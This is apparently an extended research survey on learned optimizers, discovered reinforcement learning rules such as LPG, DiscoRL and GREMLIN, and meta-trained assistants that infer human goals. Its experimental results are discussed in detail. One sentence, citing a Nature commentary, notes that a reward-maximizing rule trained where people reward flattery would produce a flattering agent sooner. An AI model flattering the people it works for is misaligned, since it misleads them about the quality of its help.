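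Celo2's meta-training still favoured the start of a run. Moudgil and colleagues sampled run lengths on a logarithmic scale, so about half the runs had fewer than 450 steps. Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026) argue in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* that restarting every run from random weights wastes computation on early steps that the optimizer already handles well. Their method, ELO, resumes with 80% probability from a saved state, which is the point of lowest loss in an earlier run before progress stalled or reversed. Because an untrained optimizer tends to fail from there, ELO first trains it to imitate a hand-written one and gradually switches to the task's own loss.

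ELO's training used the same four image datasets as Celo2's and took less than 7 GPU-hours. With Celo2's architecture, ELO beat AdamW and Muon on language models with 30 million and 124 million weights. At 1.3 billion weights it still beat Celo2 and AdamW, but Muon did best. Huang and colleagues say that their optimizers transfer across model sizes less well than strong hand-designed ones. They also found that learned optimizers overfitted ImageNet with the image distortions that worked best for AdamW, and needed stronger distortions to generalize well.

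In October 2026, Choi, Maulana and Jung (2026), in *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History*, restricted the update much more. Their optimizer stores averages of past gradients over separate periods, which become longer further back in time. The update is

Δw = −s Σₕ aₕSₕ, with aₕ ≥ 0 and Σₕ aₕ = 1

where Sₕ is the average gradient for period h. A network with about 37,000 weights chooses the proportions aₕ and the overall scale s for up to 256 weights at a time. Choi and colleagues trained it in 0.87 GPU-hours on four classifiers with at most 8,450 weights, in runs of 160 steps. The outer loss used held-out data.

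On 12 new tasks, the learned optimizer improved on Adam with default settings by an average of 5.3%, compared with 4.5% for VeLO and 2.9% for Adam tuned to each task. On the two language models, however, Adam trained the input and output layers. When the learned optimizer trained every layer of the small GPT model, the validation loss was 4.330, slightly worse than Adam's 4.285.

Celo2 did 6.0% worse than default Adam in this comparison. Choi and colleagues gave it fixed step sizes, although it is designed for users to tune them. Huang and colleagues tuned Celo2, and it beat AdamW on average in their image tests.

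| Optimizer | Meta-training | Largest language model tested | Result there |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeLO | About 4,000 TPU-months, many kinds of task | 8 billion weights | Unstable, worse than untuned Adafactor |
| Celo2 | 4.5 GPU-hours, four tiny image tasks | 1.3 billion | Stable, better than AdamW |
| ELO with Celo2's architecture | Under 7 GPU-hours, four tiny image tasks | 1.3 billion | Better than Celo2, worse than Muon |
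| Gradient recombination | 0.87 GPU-hours, four small classifiers | 110 million | Same loss as Adam |

The tie in the last row is weak evidence of scaling. Both optimizers ended with a loss of 7.41, about twice what they reached on a much smaller version of the same model, so neither seems to have trained the larger one well.

### Meta-training or built-in structure?

Researchers disagree about what makes a learned optimizer work on new tasks. Metz, Freeman and colleagues trained several designs on one task and tested them on others. Transfer was generally poor and depended more on the details of meta-training than on the architecture. In two runs with different random seeds, the optimizer at first improved on the training task and a new one, and beat hand-designed optimizers on both. It then got worse on the new task while still improving on the training task. Tuning a hand-written optimizer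 on a single task had a similar effect on two of four new tasks, so this overfitting isn't specific to learned optimizers.

STAR is evidence that structure matters, since a few changes to the same small network kept it from diverging. Celo2's results partly support each side. On a language model with 30 million weights, a version without orthogonalization had a validation loss of 3.81. Removing the rescaling of updates raised the loss to 3.96, but removing task augmentation raised it to 4.42. Task augmentation multiplies the weights of the training networks by random factors, which changes the size of their gradients. It is part of the meta-training distribution, but it probably teaches the optimizer some of the same insensitivity to scale that the rescaling builds in.

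ELO provides the strongest evidence for meta-training. An ImageNet transformer trained with the original 197-weight design reached only 32.1% accuracy. When Huang and colleagues changed how they meta-trained that design, accuracy rose to 75.2%, above AdamW's 74.0%. But the best optimizer to imitate depended on the learned optimizer's architecture. It was Adam for the original design, which treats each weight separately, and Muon for Celo2, which also operates on whole matrices.

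A learned optimizer can get an assumption from its structure or from its training tasks, but structure is more dependable on unfamiliar tasks. For example, Celo2's built-in rescaling works the same way on a network of any size, while an optimizer that learned to ignore scale only through training may stop doing so outside the range it trained on.

### Does the optimizer change the solution?

Two optimizers can reach the same loss with different weights. Suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, starts with both weights at zero, and is trained on a single example, x = (1, 2) with y = 5. Gradient descent changes the weights in proportion to x and ends at (1, 2). A simplified version of Adam, which changes both weights by the same amount, ends at (5/3, 5/3). Both solutions fit the example exactly, but for the input (3, 0) the first predicts 3 and the second predicts 5.

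Gradient descent found the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights, while simplified Adam made the largest weight as small as possible. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) shows that, in a simplified setting, Muon instead minimizes the spectral norm of a weight matrix, which is the most the matrix can stretch any input. Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extended this kind of result from linear classifiers to a broad class of neural networks. They proved that the optimizers favour different margins. A margin is how clearly a network separates its hardest training examples relative to the size of its weights, and the measure of size depends on the optimizer.

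These differences can matter after training. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* reports that a network trained with Adam may lose some of what it learned when fine-tuned with Muon. The problem is smaller with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* that researchers should design optimizers for the kind of solution they produce as well as for speed. To illustrate this, they trained a small network on three versions of a digit-recognition task, one after another. Shampoo, an optimizer that accounts for how weights affect one another's gradients, forgot less of the earlier versions than AdamW or plain gradient descent. It also stored what it learned in fewer dimensions. They stopped training on each version when its test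 error was lowest, so the advantage came from forgetting less. They describe such small examples as closer to thought experiments than to new methods.

Gradient descent tends to learn simple functions first and add complexity in stages. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) shows in simplified networks that Muon trains faster by avoiding the plateaus between these stages, and so loses the preference for simplicity. In the paper's experiments, models trained with Muon had trouble learning structure shared across tasks, and they may be more likely to rely on misleading features. A value learner trained with Muon could therefore learn each user's choices separately and miss what users have in common.

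*Same Error, Different Function* (2026) found that the optimizer determined which of several near-optimal functions a network learned from financial time series, even when the test losses were statistically indistinguishable.

An outer loss that measures only prediction error has the same limitation. In the two-weight example, the loss is zero for both solutions, so the optimizer's structure or its training on other tasks must determine which one it reaches. If both weights share a group in Choi and colleagues' design, every update is a weighted sum of past gradients, which are all multiples of (1, 2). If training converges, it ends at (1, 2), as with gradient descent. The 197-weight design treats each weight separately and could end at any pair of weights that fits the example, depending on what it learned in meta-training.

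## What do learned reinforcement learning rules inherit from their training environments?

A discovered reinforcement learning rule determines what an agent learns to predict and how rewards change its behaviour. Engineers normally make these choices themselves. In DQN, a standard hand-written method, the agent estimates how much reward each action will bring in the long run. After each step, it moves its estimate for the action it took towards

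target = r + γ × (highest estimate in the next state)

where r is the reward and γ, the discount factor, is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

The choice of discount factor γ is an inductive bias. Suppose an agent can have a reward of 1 now or a reward of 10 after 100 steps. With γ = 0.95, the later reward is worth only 0.06 now, so the agent takes the immediate one. With γ = 0.995, it is worth 6.1, so the agent waits. Anyone can find γ in the code and change it. In a learned rule, how much delayed rewards count depends partly on network weights learned from the meta-training environments.

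### A rule learned from toy problems

Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, made the first attempt to learn a complete rule of this kind. Under their rule, Learned Policy Gradient (LPG), an agent outputs its action probabilities and a vector y of 30 numbers with no assigned meaning. A recurrent network reads a stretch of the agent's experience backwards and produces two signals, π̂ for the action and ŷ for the vector. The agent's weights θ then move in the direction

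E[ π̂ ∇ log π(a|s) − c ∇ KL(y(s) ‖ ŷ) ]

where π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s. The first term makes the action more likely if π̂ is positive and less likely if it is negative. The second pulls the agent's vector towards ŷ, with a strength set by c. At first the vector means nothing. It becomes useful only if the outer loop finds a way for the network to base π̂ on it.

LPG never receives the agent's observations or the identity of its actions. Its inputs are the reward, whether the episode has ended, the discount factor, the probability of the chosen action, and the vectors for the current and next states. The same rule can therefore train an agent in a maze or on a video game. This independence is built into the rule's structure, so the outer loop does not have to learn it.

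The outer loop used 15 toy environments. Ten were small grid worlds with objects to collect, and five were "delayed chains", where the first action determines a reward that arrives at the end of the episode. On most of these environments, LPG beat A2C, a hand-written method that learns a policy together with estimates of future reward. A small network could recover similar estimates from LPG's vectors, for several discount factors, although LPG was not explicitly trained to predict future reward.

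Agents trained with Learned Policy Gradient (LPG) exceeded human scores on 14 Atari games, but LPG was still behind A2C overall. It beat A2C on *Tutankham*, learned slowly on *Breakout* and settled too early on a poor policy in *Yars' Revenge*. Including chain environments with delayed rewards in meta-training significantly improved the Atari results. These chains look nothing like Atari games, but both require the agent to connect an action with a much later reward. Oh et al. warn that such a rule may pick up unintended biases from its training environments, though they expect LPG's narrow inputs to make this harder.

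### From 57 games to 103

At Google DeepMind, Oh and colleagues (2025) scaled up this approach and published the result, DiscoRL, in *Nature*. Discovery starts from a "meta-network" with random weights, so the first update rule is random. Hundreds of agents share the meta-network, each in its own environment. Each agent outputs its action probabilities and a set of predictions with no preset meaning. The meta-network takes the agent's actions, rewards and predictions as input and outputs targets for the action probabilities and predictions. The agent then changes its weights to bring its outputs closer to those targets.

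The outer loop then differentiates through these updates to find how a small change to the meta-network would have affected the agents' rewards. It uses the resulting meta-gradient to improve the rule for all agents at once. Once discovery ends, the frozen rule trains new agents from scratch. By then, some of the predictions had come to signal large upcoming rewards, and others to signal how random the agent's future choices would be.

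The team discovered two rules with different training sets.

| Environments | Disco57 | Disco103 |
|---|---|---|
| 57 Atari games | Training | Training |
| ProcGen (games with generated levels) and DMLab-30 (3D tasks) | Unseen | Training |
| *Crafter*, *NetHack* and *Sokoban* | Unseen | Unseen |

*[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a reader's summary of the *Nature* paper, reports that Disco57 had an interquartile mean of 13.86 on Atari, higher than earlier hand-designed rules achieved. (This is the average of the middle half of the scores, which researchers usually scale so that random play is 0 and a human tester is 1.) But Disco57 was trained on those games, so the evidence of transfer comes from the other benchmarks. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues report that the rule performed well on them despite very different observations and actions.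 It also worked for agents with many more weights and much more data than the agents used to discover it.

Disco103 was a stronger rule than Disco57. Its training set was larger, more varied and more difficult, so comparing the two rules does not show which difference mattered most.

Training on more games cannot remove every bias. In a *Nature* commentary, Lehman (2025) points out that the meta-network's design defines the set of rules the outer loop can search, which effectively excludes very different kinds of reinforcement learning. The goal of maximizing reward also comes from outside the rule. If people reward flattery, a better rule of this kind will produce a flattering agent sooner.

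### Random games instead of human-made ones

People designed all 103 of those environments. Gaspard (2026), in *GREMLIN*, tested whether random neural networks could supply the games instead. Each game has a state of 32 numbers, four actions and exactly 128 steps. One random network determines how the state changes after each action, and two others determine the reward:

reward = −½ (if the action differs from a fixed random strategy) + ½ f(next state)

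where f is between −1 and 1. Gaspard kept only games in which a variant of DQN learned to beat simple patterns such as repeating one action, and chose 16 of them. A rule of the DiscoRL type then trained on these games for 224.8 million steps.

Gaspard froze the rule and used it to train new agents on 26 games: the 16 training games, four more random games and six human-designed games. On all 26, the agents scored higher on average than agents trained with the rule's initial random weights. On the four new random games, the rule closed 96% of the gap between random play and DQN, about as much as on the training games. DQN still scored higher on 25 of the 26 games, including all six human-designed ones. The table gives the average score of five agents on each of those six after 4 million steps.

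| Game | Untrained rule | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Acrobot* | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| *LunarLander* | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| *Breakout* | 1.42 | 3.48 | 1.55 | 9.18 |
| *Space Invaders* | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| *Q\*bert* | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| *Seaquest* | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

In *Acrobot*, an agent swings a jointed arm and loses a point at each step until the arm reaches a certain height. It has to build up momentum before its actions can improve its score. After 500,000 steps, GREMLIN's agents almost always failed, while DQN's had nearly reached their final score. By 4 million steps, four of GREMLIN's five agents had learned to reach the goal.

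Gaspard suggests that the random games may have included few problems that require long-term planning. These games reward or penalize every action immediately and end after 128 steps, whereas an episode can last 500 steps in *Acrobot* and 27,000 decisions in the Atari games. The benefit of delayed chains for LPG supports this explanation, but Gaspard did not test it by training a second rule on longer games or sparser rewards.

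The rule may also have had too little training. Disco57 took about 34 billion steps to discover, roughly 150 times as many as this rule. We also cannot tell from one discovery run how much of the result was luck. Even agents trained by the same frozen rule differed widely. In *Space Invaders*, three scored between 271 and 284, while the other two scored 19 and 34.

Disco103 had trained on *Breakout* during its discovery, yet it barely beat the untrained rule on that game in Gaspard's experiments. During discovery, its agents processed screen images with large networks and learned for 20 million to 200 million steps. Gaspard's agents were small networks that read the console's 128 bytes of memory and learned for only 4 million steps. An update rule's training environment therefore includes the learner as well as the game, much as a learned optimizer depends on the network sizes and run lengths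 used in its meta-training. Disco103 still beat DQN on *Q\*bert* and *Seaquest*, so the new conditions did not hurt it in every game.

### A partner that is also learning

Disco103's training environments also each contained only one learner, so the environment never adapted to what the agent had learned. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (Luo and Li, November 2026) tested the rule in cooperative tasks with a partner that was learning at the same time.

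The main baseline was MAPPO, a hand-written method for training teams. The experiments also included IPPO, in which each agent learns independently, and OPEN, a learned optimizer used in place of Adam within MAPPO. The partner learned either from its games with the agent ("coupled" training) or for just as long in a separate copy of the environment ("decoupled" training). After training, the agent played with the untrained version of its partner and with ten unfamiliar partners. Most of the main comparisons used 12 matched training runs.

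On three simple games, Disco103 scored lower than MAPPO in all 24 matched runs and beat IPPO in only one game. Team scores could also be misleading. In a navigation task, a team trained with Disco103 improved by 1.07 points over 131,080 steps, but when the trained agent played with its partner's original version, the team scored 0.12 points less than before training. The improvement depended on changes in the partner and on how the two had adapted to each other.

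With eight times as much training, Disco103 slightly overtook MAPPO on the navigation score, 1.83 to 1.74. However, its teams completed the task in only 68% of episodes, compared with 95% for MAPPO. With unfamiliar partners, Disco103's completion rate was 46% and MAPPO's was 95%. Completion requires both agents to be at their goals at the same time, so teams that often stop nearby can score well without finishing.

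In a flocking task where one agent can shelter the other from the wind, Disco103 did much better when its partner learned alongside it. Its average score over training was about 0.3 with this coupled training and between −0.17 and −0.49 with decoupled training, while MAPPO scored between 0.45 and 0.56 either way. The gap between Disco103's two results grew from 0.47 with no sheltering to 0.79 as Luo and Li strengthened the sheltering effect, which they describe as a scaling law. More than half of the largest gap must therefore have a cause other than sheltering.

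The results for *Overcooked*, in which two cooks make soup in a cramped kitchen, seem to favour Disco103, which scored 10.0 with unfamiliar partners, compared with 3.0 for MAPPO. With its own training partner, however, Disco103 scored only 2.8, compared with 18.5 for MAPPO and 0.1 for OPEN. Luo and Li conclude that MAPPO's agents had learned rigid habits. MAPPO's agents and their new partners got in each other's way in 28% of steps, compared with 13% for Disco103's agents.

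Agents scored lower with the new partners after training than before it, by 3.4 points with Disco103, 6.6 with OPEN and 9.8 with MAPPO. Most of the points came from games with two scripted partners, which can carry out every step of the recipe, so an agent that has learned little may do well by staying out of their way. The *Overcooked* results are therefore weak evidence that Disco103 had learned to cooperate.

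Luo and Li trace part of Disco103's behaviour to its discovery. With a learning partner, changing the rule's weights η affects the agent's later reward J in two ways:

dJ/dη = effect through the agent's own policy + effect through the partner's response

In a single-agent game the second term is always zero, so the outer loop never trained the rule to account for it. This is a plausible inherited bias, and it would matter for a value learner whose users change their requests in response to its behaviour. But MAPPO does not account for the partner's response either, so this bias alone cannot explain why MAPPO usually did better. Luo and Li acknowledge that the two systems also differ in their networks and in how they store experience.

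### Which rules are easiest to inspect?

A designer might prefer a rule whose biases people can read. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways of producing a learning rule. The first trains a black-box neural network. Distillation trains a second network to imitate the first, and symbolic distillation searches for a formula that does the same. In the last approach, a language model writes the rule as code and improves it using test results. The paper's summary rates each approach, but its interpretability ratings are subjective.

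| Approach | Interpretability | Experience needed | Scaling to complex rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box network | Bad | High | Best |
| Distillation into a network | Bad | No extra | Good |
| Symbolic distillation | Medium | No extra | Bad |
| Code from a language model | Good | Low | Medium |

The formulas were often hard to read because they contained many unexplained constants. They also did not generalize better than the networks, although earlier work had suggested they would. Code from the language model was easier to follow, and the model explained each proposal in words.

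In one test, the learned part was the penalty that PPO, a widely used hand-written method, places on large changes in behaviour. The language model's versions did worst on the training games and best on new ones. Goldie and colleagues attribute this pattern to the versions' similarity to PPO, where the search started. These rules therefore inherited much of their bias from a human design. In other tests, the language model's optimizers had a step size tuned for each new environment, but the black-box rules did not. When a non-recurrent version of OPEN had many unusual inputs, the language model failed to write a good rule and the black-box network did much better. Each result comes from a single meta-training run, and the language model was o3-mini, which is far weaker than current ones.

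The algorithms that a language-model system discovers also depend on the tasks used to develop the system. In *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2026) tuned the prompts of such a system on different numbers of generated tasks. Prompts tuned on more tasks led to better algorithms, including in areas of machine learning that the tuning tasks didn't cover.

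More recent work shows that reading the code can help explain a weak result. In *RLDiscover*, Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite five parts of working reinforcement learning programs. The average score improved on all 26 combinations of task and algorithm, but by only 1.4% for one program that trained a simulated four-legged robot. The code showed that three of that program's five parts had not changed. It still trained its reward estimates with squared error, which gives large errors a large influence, while nearly all the other winning programs limited that influence. Li and colleagues concluded that the search had stalled and restarted it from a better program, which then improved by 27.3%.

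Readable code does not show where a bias came from. Sixteen of the 17 winning programs based on one algorithm, and all five based on PPO, used a loss that limits the influence of large errors. Li and colleagues think the search repeatedly discovered a useful mechanism. The loss could also be common because the language model tends to suggest it, since the same system proposed all the programs. Reading the code also does not always show how well a program will work. One program for a robot that picks up and places objects scored 2.9, 2,887.3 and 3.9 in three runs that differed only in their random seed.

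Researchers have to discover a black-box rule's biases by experiment. Luo (2026) did this for Disco103 in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*. Disco103's meta-network has a memory that lasts throughout an agent's training. Luo multiplied every reward in *Catch*, a simple game of catching a falling object, by factors from 0.001 to 1,000, and agents learned well across the whole range. When Luo reset the rule's memory to zero after every update, they learned well only with factors of 1 or more. Disco103 therefore needs its memory to handle very small rewards.

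That memory can also carry a mistaken assumption. Luo copied the memory from an agent trained with very large rewards into a new agent with very small ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect play, the new agent scored 0.53 if the memory could change during training, but only 0.02 if Luo restored the copied memory after every update. With memory from an agent trained on equally small rewards, the scores were about 0.9 either way.

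Such tests can mislead when the agents learn from different amounts of old experience. In another of Luo's experiments, Disco103 seemed to adapt much better than DQN after the controls in *Catch* were reversed, but DQN was learning from a larger store of old experience, much of it from before the reversal. When Luo gave DQN a store of the same size as Disco103's, DQN did slightly better.

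## How can a system learn in advance how to update on human feedback?

An assistant that helps a person usually gets no numerical reward like the one Disco103's agents receive from their games, so it must infer what the person wants from choices, corrections and other behaviour. Meta-training can teach it how to do this before it starts working with that person. One approach trains the assistant with simulated people who want different things. Another uses data from many people to train a reward model, which scores possible answers or actions, to adapt to a new person from a few examples.

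### The assistance game

In an assistance game, a person and an assistant act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but only the person knows what the reward depends on. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) writes the reward at each step as R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), where s is the state, aᴴ and aᴿ are the actions of the person and the assistant, and θ stands for what the person wants. Both players know the prior p(θ), but only the person observes θ. Neither gets a bonus for teaching or learning, but both are worthwhile because an assistant that knows more about θ earns more reward for the pair.

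Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, write the total expected reward as

J(π_H, π_R) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ R(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ; θ) ]

where γ is the discount factor. The human policy π_H depends on the state and on θ, while the assistant's policy π_R depends only on the history of states and actions. The expectation averages over draws of θ, so each θ is a task, and training the assistant to maximize J is an outer loop like the one in RL². For a fixed human policy, the best assistant acts on the belief

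P(θ | history) ∝ p(θ) Πₜ π_H(aₜᴴ | sₜ, θ)

The assistant's prior comes from the wishes sampled in training, and its likelihood comes from the simulated person. As in the earlier example of short and long answers, the same behaviour changes the assistant's belief less if the simulated person's choices were noisier.

Early methods could exactly solve only tiny versions of such games. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues reduced the computation exponentially by using the fact that the human knows θ and everything the robot knows. Their method also works when the human is not perfectly rational. In the larger games they solved, the human chose actions that taught the robot about θ, and the robot interpreted them as teaching. What the robot learns from an action therefore depends on whether it expects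 the human to be teaching.

### Learning with a stand-in for the person

In *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019) did not calculate a solution but trained the assistant together with a "principal", a network that stands in for the human. The two move around a 5 × 5 grid containing ten objects of two classes. The pair earns 1 point for each object of the target class it collects and loses 1 point for any other object. Only the principal's input shows which class is the target.

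Each game lasts ten steps. Both networks are recurrent. Their memories reset before each game, and their weights change only after the game ends. The assistant therefore has to learn the target during the game by watching the principal, and it can hold what it learns only in its activations. After training, Woodward and colleagues tested ten pairs on 100 new layouts, with and without a penalty of 0.4 points for each of the principal's moves.

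| Team | Score with no penalty | Score with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Principal alone | 4.0 | 1.2 |
| Principal and an assistant without memory | 4.1 | 2.0 |
| Principal and assistant | 4.6 | 3.6 |
| Principal and an assistant that is told the target | 4.9 | 4.0 |

With the penalty, the assistant closed 86% of the gap between a principal working alone and a pair with a fully informed assistant. The assistant itself earned 3.2 of the pair's 3.6 points. The assistant without memory did much worse, so most of this benefit came from learning within the game.

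*Training an Interactive Helper* (2019), a shorter paper by the same three researchers, shows most clearly that the assistant could learn even when the principal did nothing. Objects appear one at a time at the ends of a row of five cells, and the principal pays a small penalty for moving. The principal collects the first object if it is good and stays still if it is bad. Either way, the helper then collects the good objects for the rest of the game. The pair scored 9.29 out of about 10, compared with 5.99 for a principal trained alone, and the principal moved about 4 times per game instead of 29.

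The object classes determine which wishes the assistant can consider. The assistant in the grid has only two hypotheses, so a person who wanted exactly three objects of one class could not convey this. The assistant's model of human behavior comes from the stand-in. Staying still reveals a bad object only because this stand-in always moves for a good one, and a person who was just slow to start would send the same signal.

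The game's rules also affect how the assistant gathers evidence. When Woodward and colleagues limited each player's view to the neighbouring cells, the assistant followed the principal until it saw a revealing move, then collected objects on its own. In another version, the assistant was given the target in half of the games, so the principal could not assume that it needed help. The assistant learned to signal that it needed help by moving into the principal's view. The principal responded by stepping towards the object only if the assistant should collect it.

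Woodward and colleagues then replaced the principal with people. Ten participants unfamiliar with the research each played 20 games with an assistant and 20 without one, collecting either lemons or plums. They averaged 4.2 points with the assistant and 3.8 without it. The assistant and its original principal scored 4.6.

In 12% of the games with people, the assistant collected the wrong fruit throughout. The average score in the remaining games was 4.7, as good as with the original principal, so the assistant could coordinate with people once it had inferred the right goal. The averages also imply that people scored far lower when the assistant inferred the wrong goal than when they played alone.

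Woodward and colleagues acknowledge that the assistant can learn only from kinds of behaviour that emerged in training. Pairs also developed arbitrary habits. In the version with limited views, both players tended to set off in the same direction on the first step, but the direction differed between training runs. Woodward and colleagues suggest that training each assistant with many partners might reduce this problem.

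People may also behave normally without thinking about the assistant. *Learning to Assist Agents by Observing Them* (Keurulainen, Westerlund and colleagues, 2021) trained a helper for agents whose behaviour did not take it into account. Each agent always walked to one of four coloured goals in a small grid. The helper watched the first four steps of four of an agent's journeys, then decided whether to accept a penalty to open a shortcut through a wall in a new layout.

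The helper was rewarded only for the agent's success, but its network learned to group the agents by goal. Its average return was −4.66, compared with −4.82 for a helper that could not watch the agents first and −4.48 for one that was told the goal. Training the network beforehand to predict either the agents' next actions or their goals raised the return to −4.59. Recordings of what people do, without labels for what they want, might therefore be enough to prepare an assistant to infer goals. But this helper was trained on only four goals, and nothing in that training rewarded it for recognizing others.

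### A game with 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals

Laidlaw and colleagues designed an assistance game with, by their estimate, about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier assistance games. In their version of the building game *Minecraft*, a person sees the plan of a house and the assistant does not. The score rises by one point when either player correctly places or removes a block, and falls by one point for each mistake. The grid has 11 × 10 × 10 cells and ten block types (including air), and each possible goal is a house smaller than the grid.

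The assistant's prior is much narrower than that number suggests, because the training goals were houses that people had built in *Minecraft*. The test houses were new but came from the same collection, so the experiments do not show how well the assistant would help someone build a ship. The goal also stays fixed throughout the game, which leaves out people who change their minds halfway through.

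PPO, the standard method, failed at this game. Early in training, most of the assistant's blocks were wrong, so it learned to place almost none. Even with extra training signals, it built only about 7% of the house. AssistanceZero separates inference from action. One part of its network, trained mainly with log loss, approximates the posterior over the hidden house given the history, and another predicts the person's next action. A search procedure uses both to compare possible plans. With the same simulated person, AssistanceZero built 27% of the house and reduced the person's block placements and removals from 200 to 158.

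To choose the simulated person, Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people in 18 building sessions, half of them with an experienced player as assistant. They then compared eight models of human behaviour. The table gives the log loss of four of these models in predicting what people did when building alone.

| Simulated person | Log loss | House completed after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Maximizes reward, trained with PPO | 12.23 | 99% |
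| Maximizes reward, trained with the game-playing method AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitates the recordings | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitates the recordings and plans ahead | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The reward-maximizing models built much faster than people and predicted their actions badly. The pure imitators predicted actions best, but their errors accumulated, so they finished less of the house than people did. Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant with each of the eight models and tested it with all the others. The assistants trained with models that imitate and plan did best. Those trained with reward maximizers did worst, although theoretical work commonly assumes that people act almost optimally, as reward maximizers do.

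Laidlaw and colleagues tested AssistanceZero, the assistant trained with the last simulated person in the table, with 16 human participants. Each participant built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained by imitation, and with a human expert, in random order. On average, they rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed by how it learned from corrections. For example, after a person removed one or two wrong blocks, it would remove others like them.

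This is good evidence that meta-training with simulated people can produce an assistant that helps real people with goals it has not seen. The evidence that this method beats imitation is weaker, because the assistant trained by imitation learned from only nine sessions with a human assistant. Laidlaw and colleagues also did not compare AssistanceZero with full reinforcement learning from human feedback, which they considered hard to apply in this game.

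### Simulated users for language models

Laidlaw and colleagues propose extending this method to chat assistants. The wishes would be written task descriptions, one language model would play the person, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. An assistant trained this way would have a reason to ask questions, since its reward would depend on the whole conversation.

Researchers have since built systems of this kind. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) gets the wishes from real chatbot conversations by having a language model summarize what each user wanted to achieve. It then trains an assistant by reinforcement learning on conversations with a simulated user. The paper identifies the simulator as a source of the gap between training and real use, since real users rephrase things confusingly, skip steps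 and get frustrated.

A language model trained to be a good assistant may be poor at simulating a user. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) reports that prompting such models to play users did not work well, so the researchers trained a model on real users' messages instead. Assistants performed worse in conversations with this more realistic simulated user, so tests with the usual prompted simulators may overestimate how well assistants would do with people.

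The simulation can also target a particular skill. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) starts with complete descriptions of what a user wants and withholds parts of them. The assistant learns to ask about the missing parts within a limited number of turns, so the choice of what to withhold determines what it learns to be uncertain about. Tests with real users then measure both the quality of the result and how much effort the conversation takes.

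### Learning a starting point for rewards

A reward model can learn from people's data directly, without a simulated person. It still needs a human model, but here the designer writes it as a formula. In inverse reinforcement learning, the system infers a reward function from demonstrations. Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2019), in *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that a demonstrator follows a path τ with probability

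P(τ) ∝ exp(R(τ))

where R(τ) is the path's total reward. A path worth two points more than another is then about 7.4 times as probable. Xu and colleagues used MAML to find initial weights for a neural reward function, so that a few gradient steps on some demonstrations of a task also make its other demonstrations more probable.

The starting point acts as a prior because a few steps cannot move the weights far. Suppose a reward function has one weight, and each step closes 10% of the remaining distance to the value that best fits the demonstrations. After one step, 90% of the original distance remains, and after 20 steps, 12%. With a quadratic loss, stopping early gives the same answer as a Gaussian prior centred on the starting point, and fewer steps correspond to a narrower prior. Xu and colleagues note that this is only a rough description of deep networks. On new tasks, their results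 kept improving with up to 20 steps, even for a model trained with only one step. Users can therefore weaken the prior after the outer loop has stopped by taking more steps.

In one test, an agent had to move through simulated houses and sometimes carry an object to another place. Its reward function started from weights meta-trained on 1,004 tasks. Given five demonstrations of a new task in an unfamiliar house, the agent succeeded 82.6% of the time. The success rate was 76.5% when the reward function started from random weights and 73.3% when it started from ordinary training on all the tasks pooled. Pooled training was therefore worse than no earlier training, even though the same tasks helped when the outer loop trained for adaptation.

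### From demonstrations to a user's choices

Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, applied the same idea to language models in a method called Meta Reward Modeling. The reward that user i gives to answer y for prompt x is

rᵢ(x, y) = Σₖ wᵢₖ φₖ(x, y)

Each φₖ is a base reward function that all users share, and wᵢₖ is the weight user i gives it. The human model is the Bradley–Terry formula. The inner loop applies the MAML step to a few of a user's choices but changes only that user's weights.

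The outer loop then uses other choices by the same users to improve both the starting weights w₀ and the base functions. After meta-training, the base functions are frozen.

The outer loop also gives more influence to users whom the adapted model predicts badly. It multiplies each user's loss L by σ((L − τ)/γ), where τ is a threshold near the middle of the users' losses and γ, set to 0.5, controls how sharply the multiplier changes with L. The multiplier is 0.73 for a loss 0.5 above the threshold and 0.27 for a loss 0.5 below it. In effect, this makes unusual users more common in the meta-training distribution.

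Cai and colleagues used two datasets of real preferences. PRISM has 1,287 people with about six conversations each. Reddit TLDR has 40 people who each compared thousands of pairs of summaries. Meta-training used data from half of the people. For each remaining person, the system adapted to some of their choices and predicted other choices by the same person.

| Accuracy for new users | One model for everyone | Best rival that adapts to users | Meta Reward Modeling |
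|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 64.2% | 64.5% | 64.9% |
| Reddit TLDR, 100 comparisons per training user | 67.8% | 68.6% | 69.0% |
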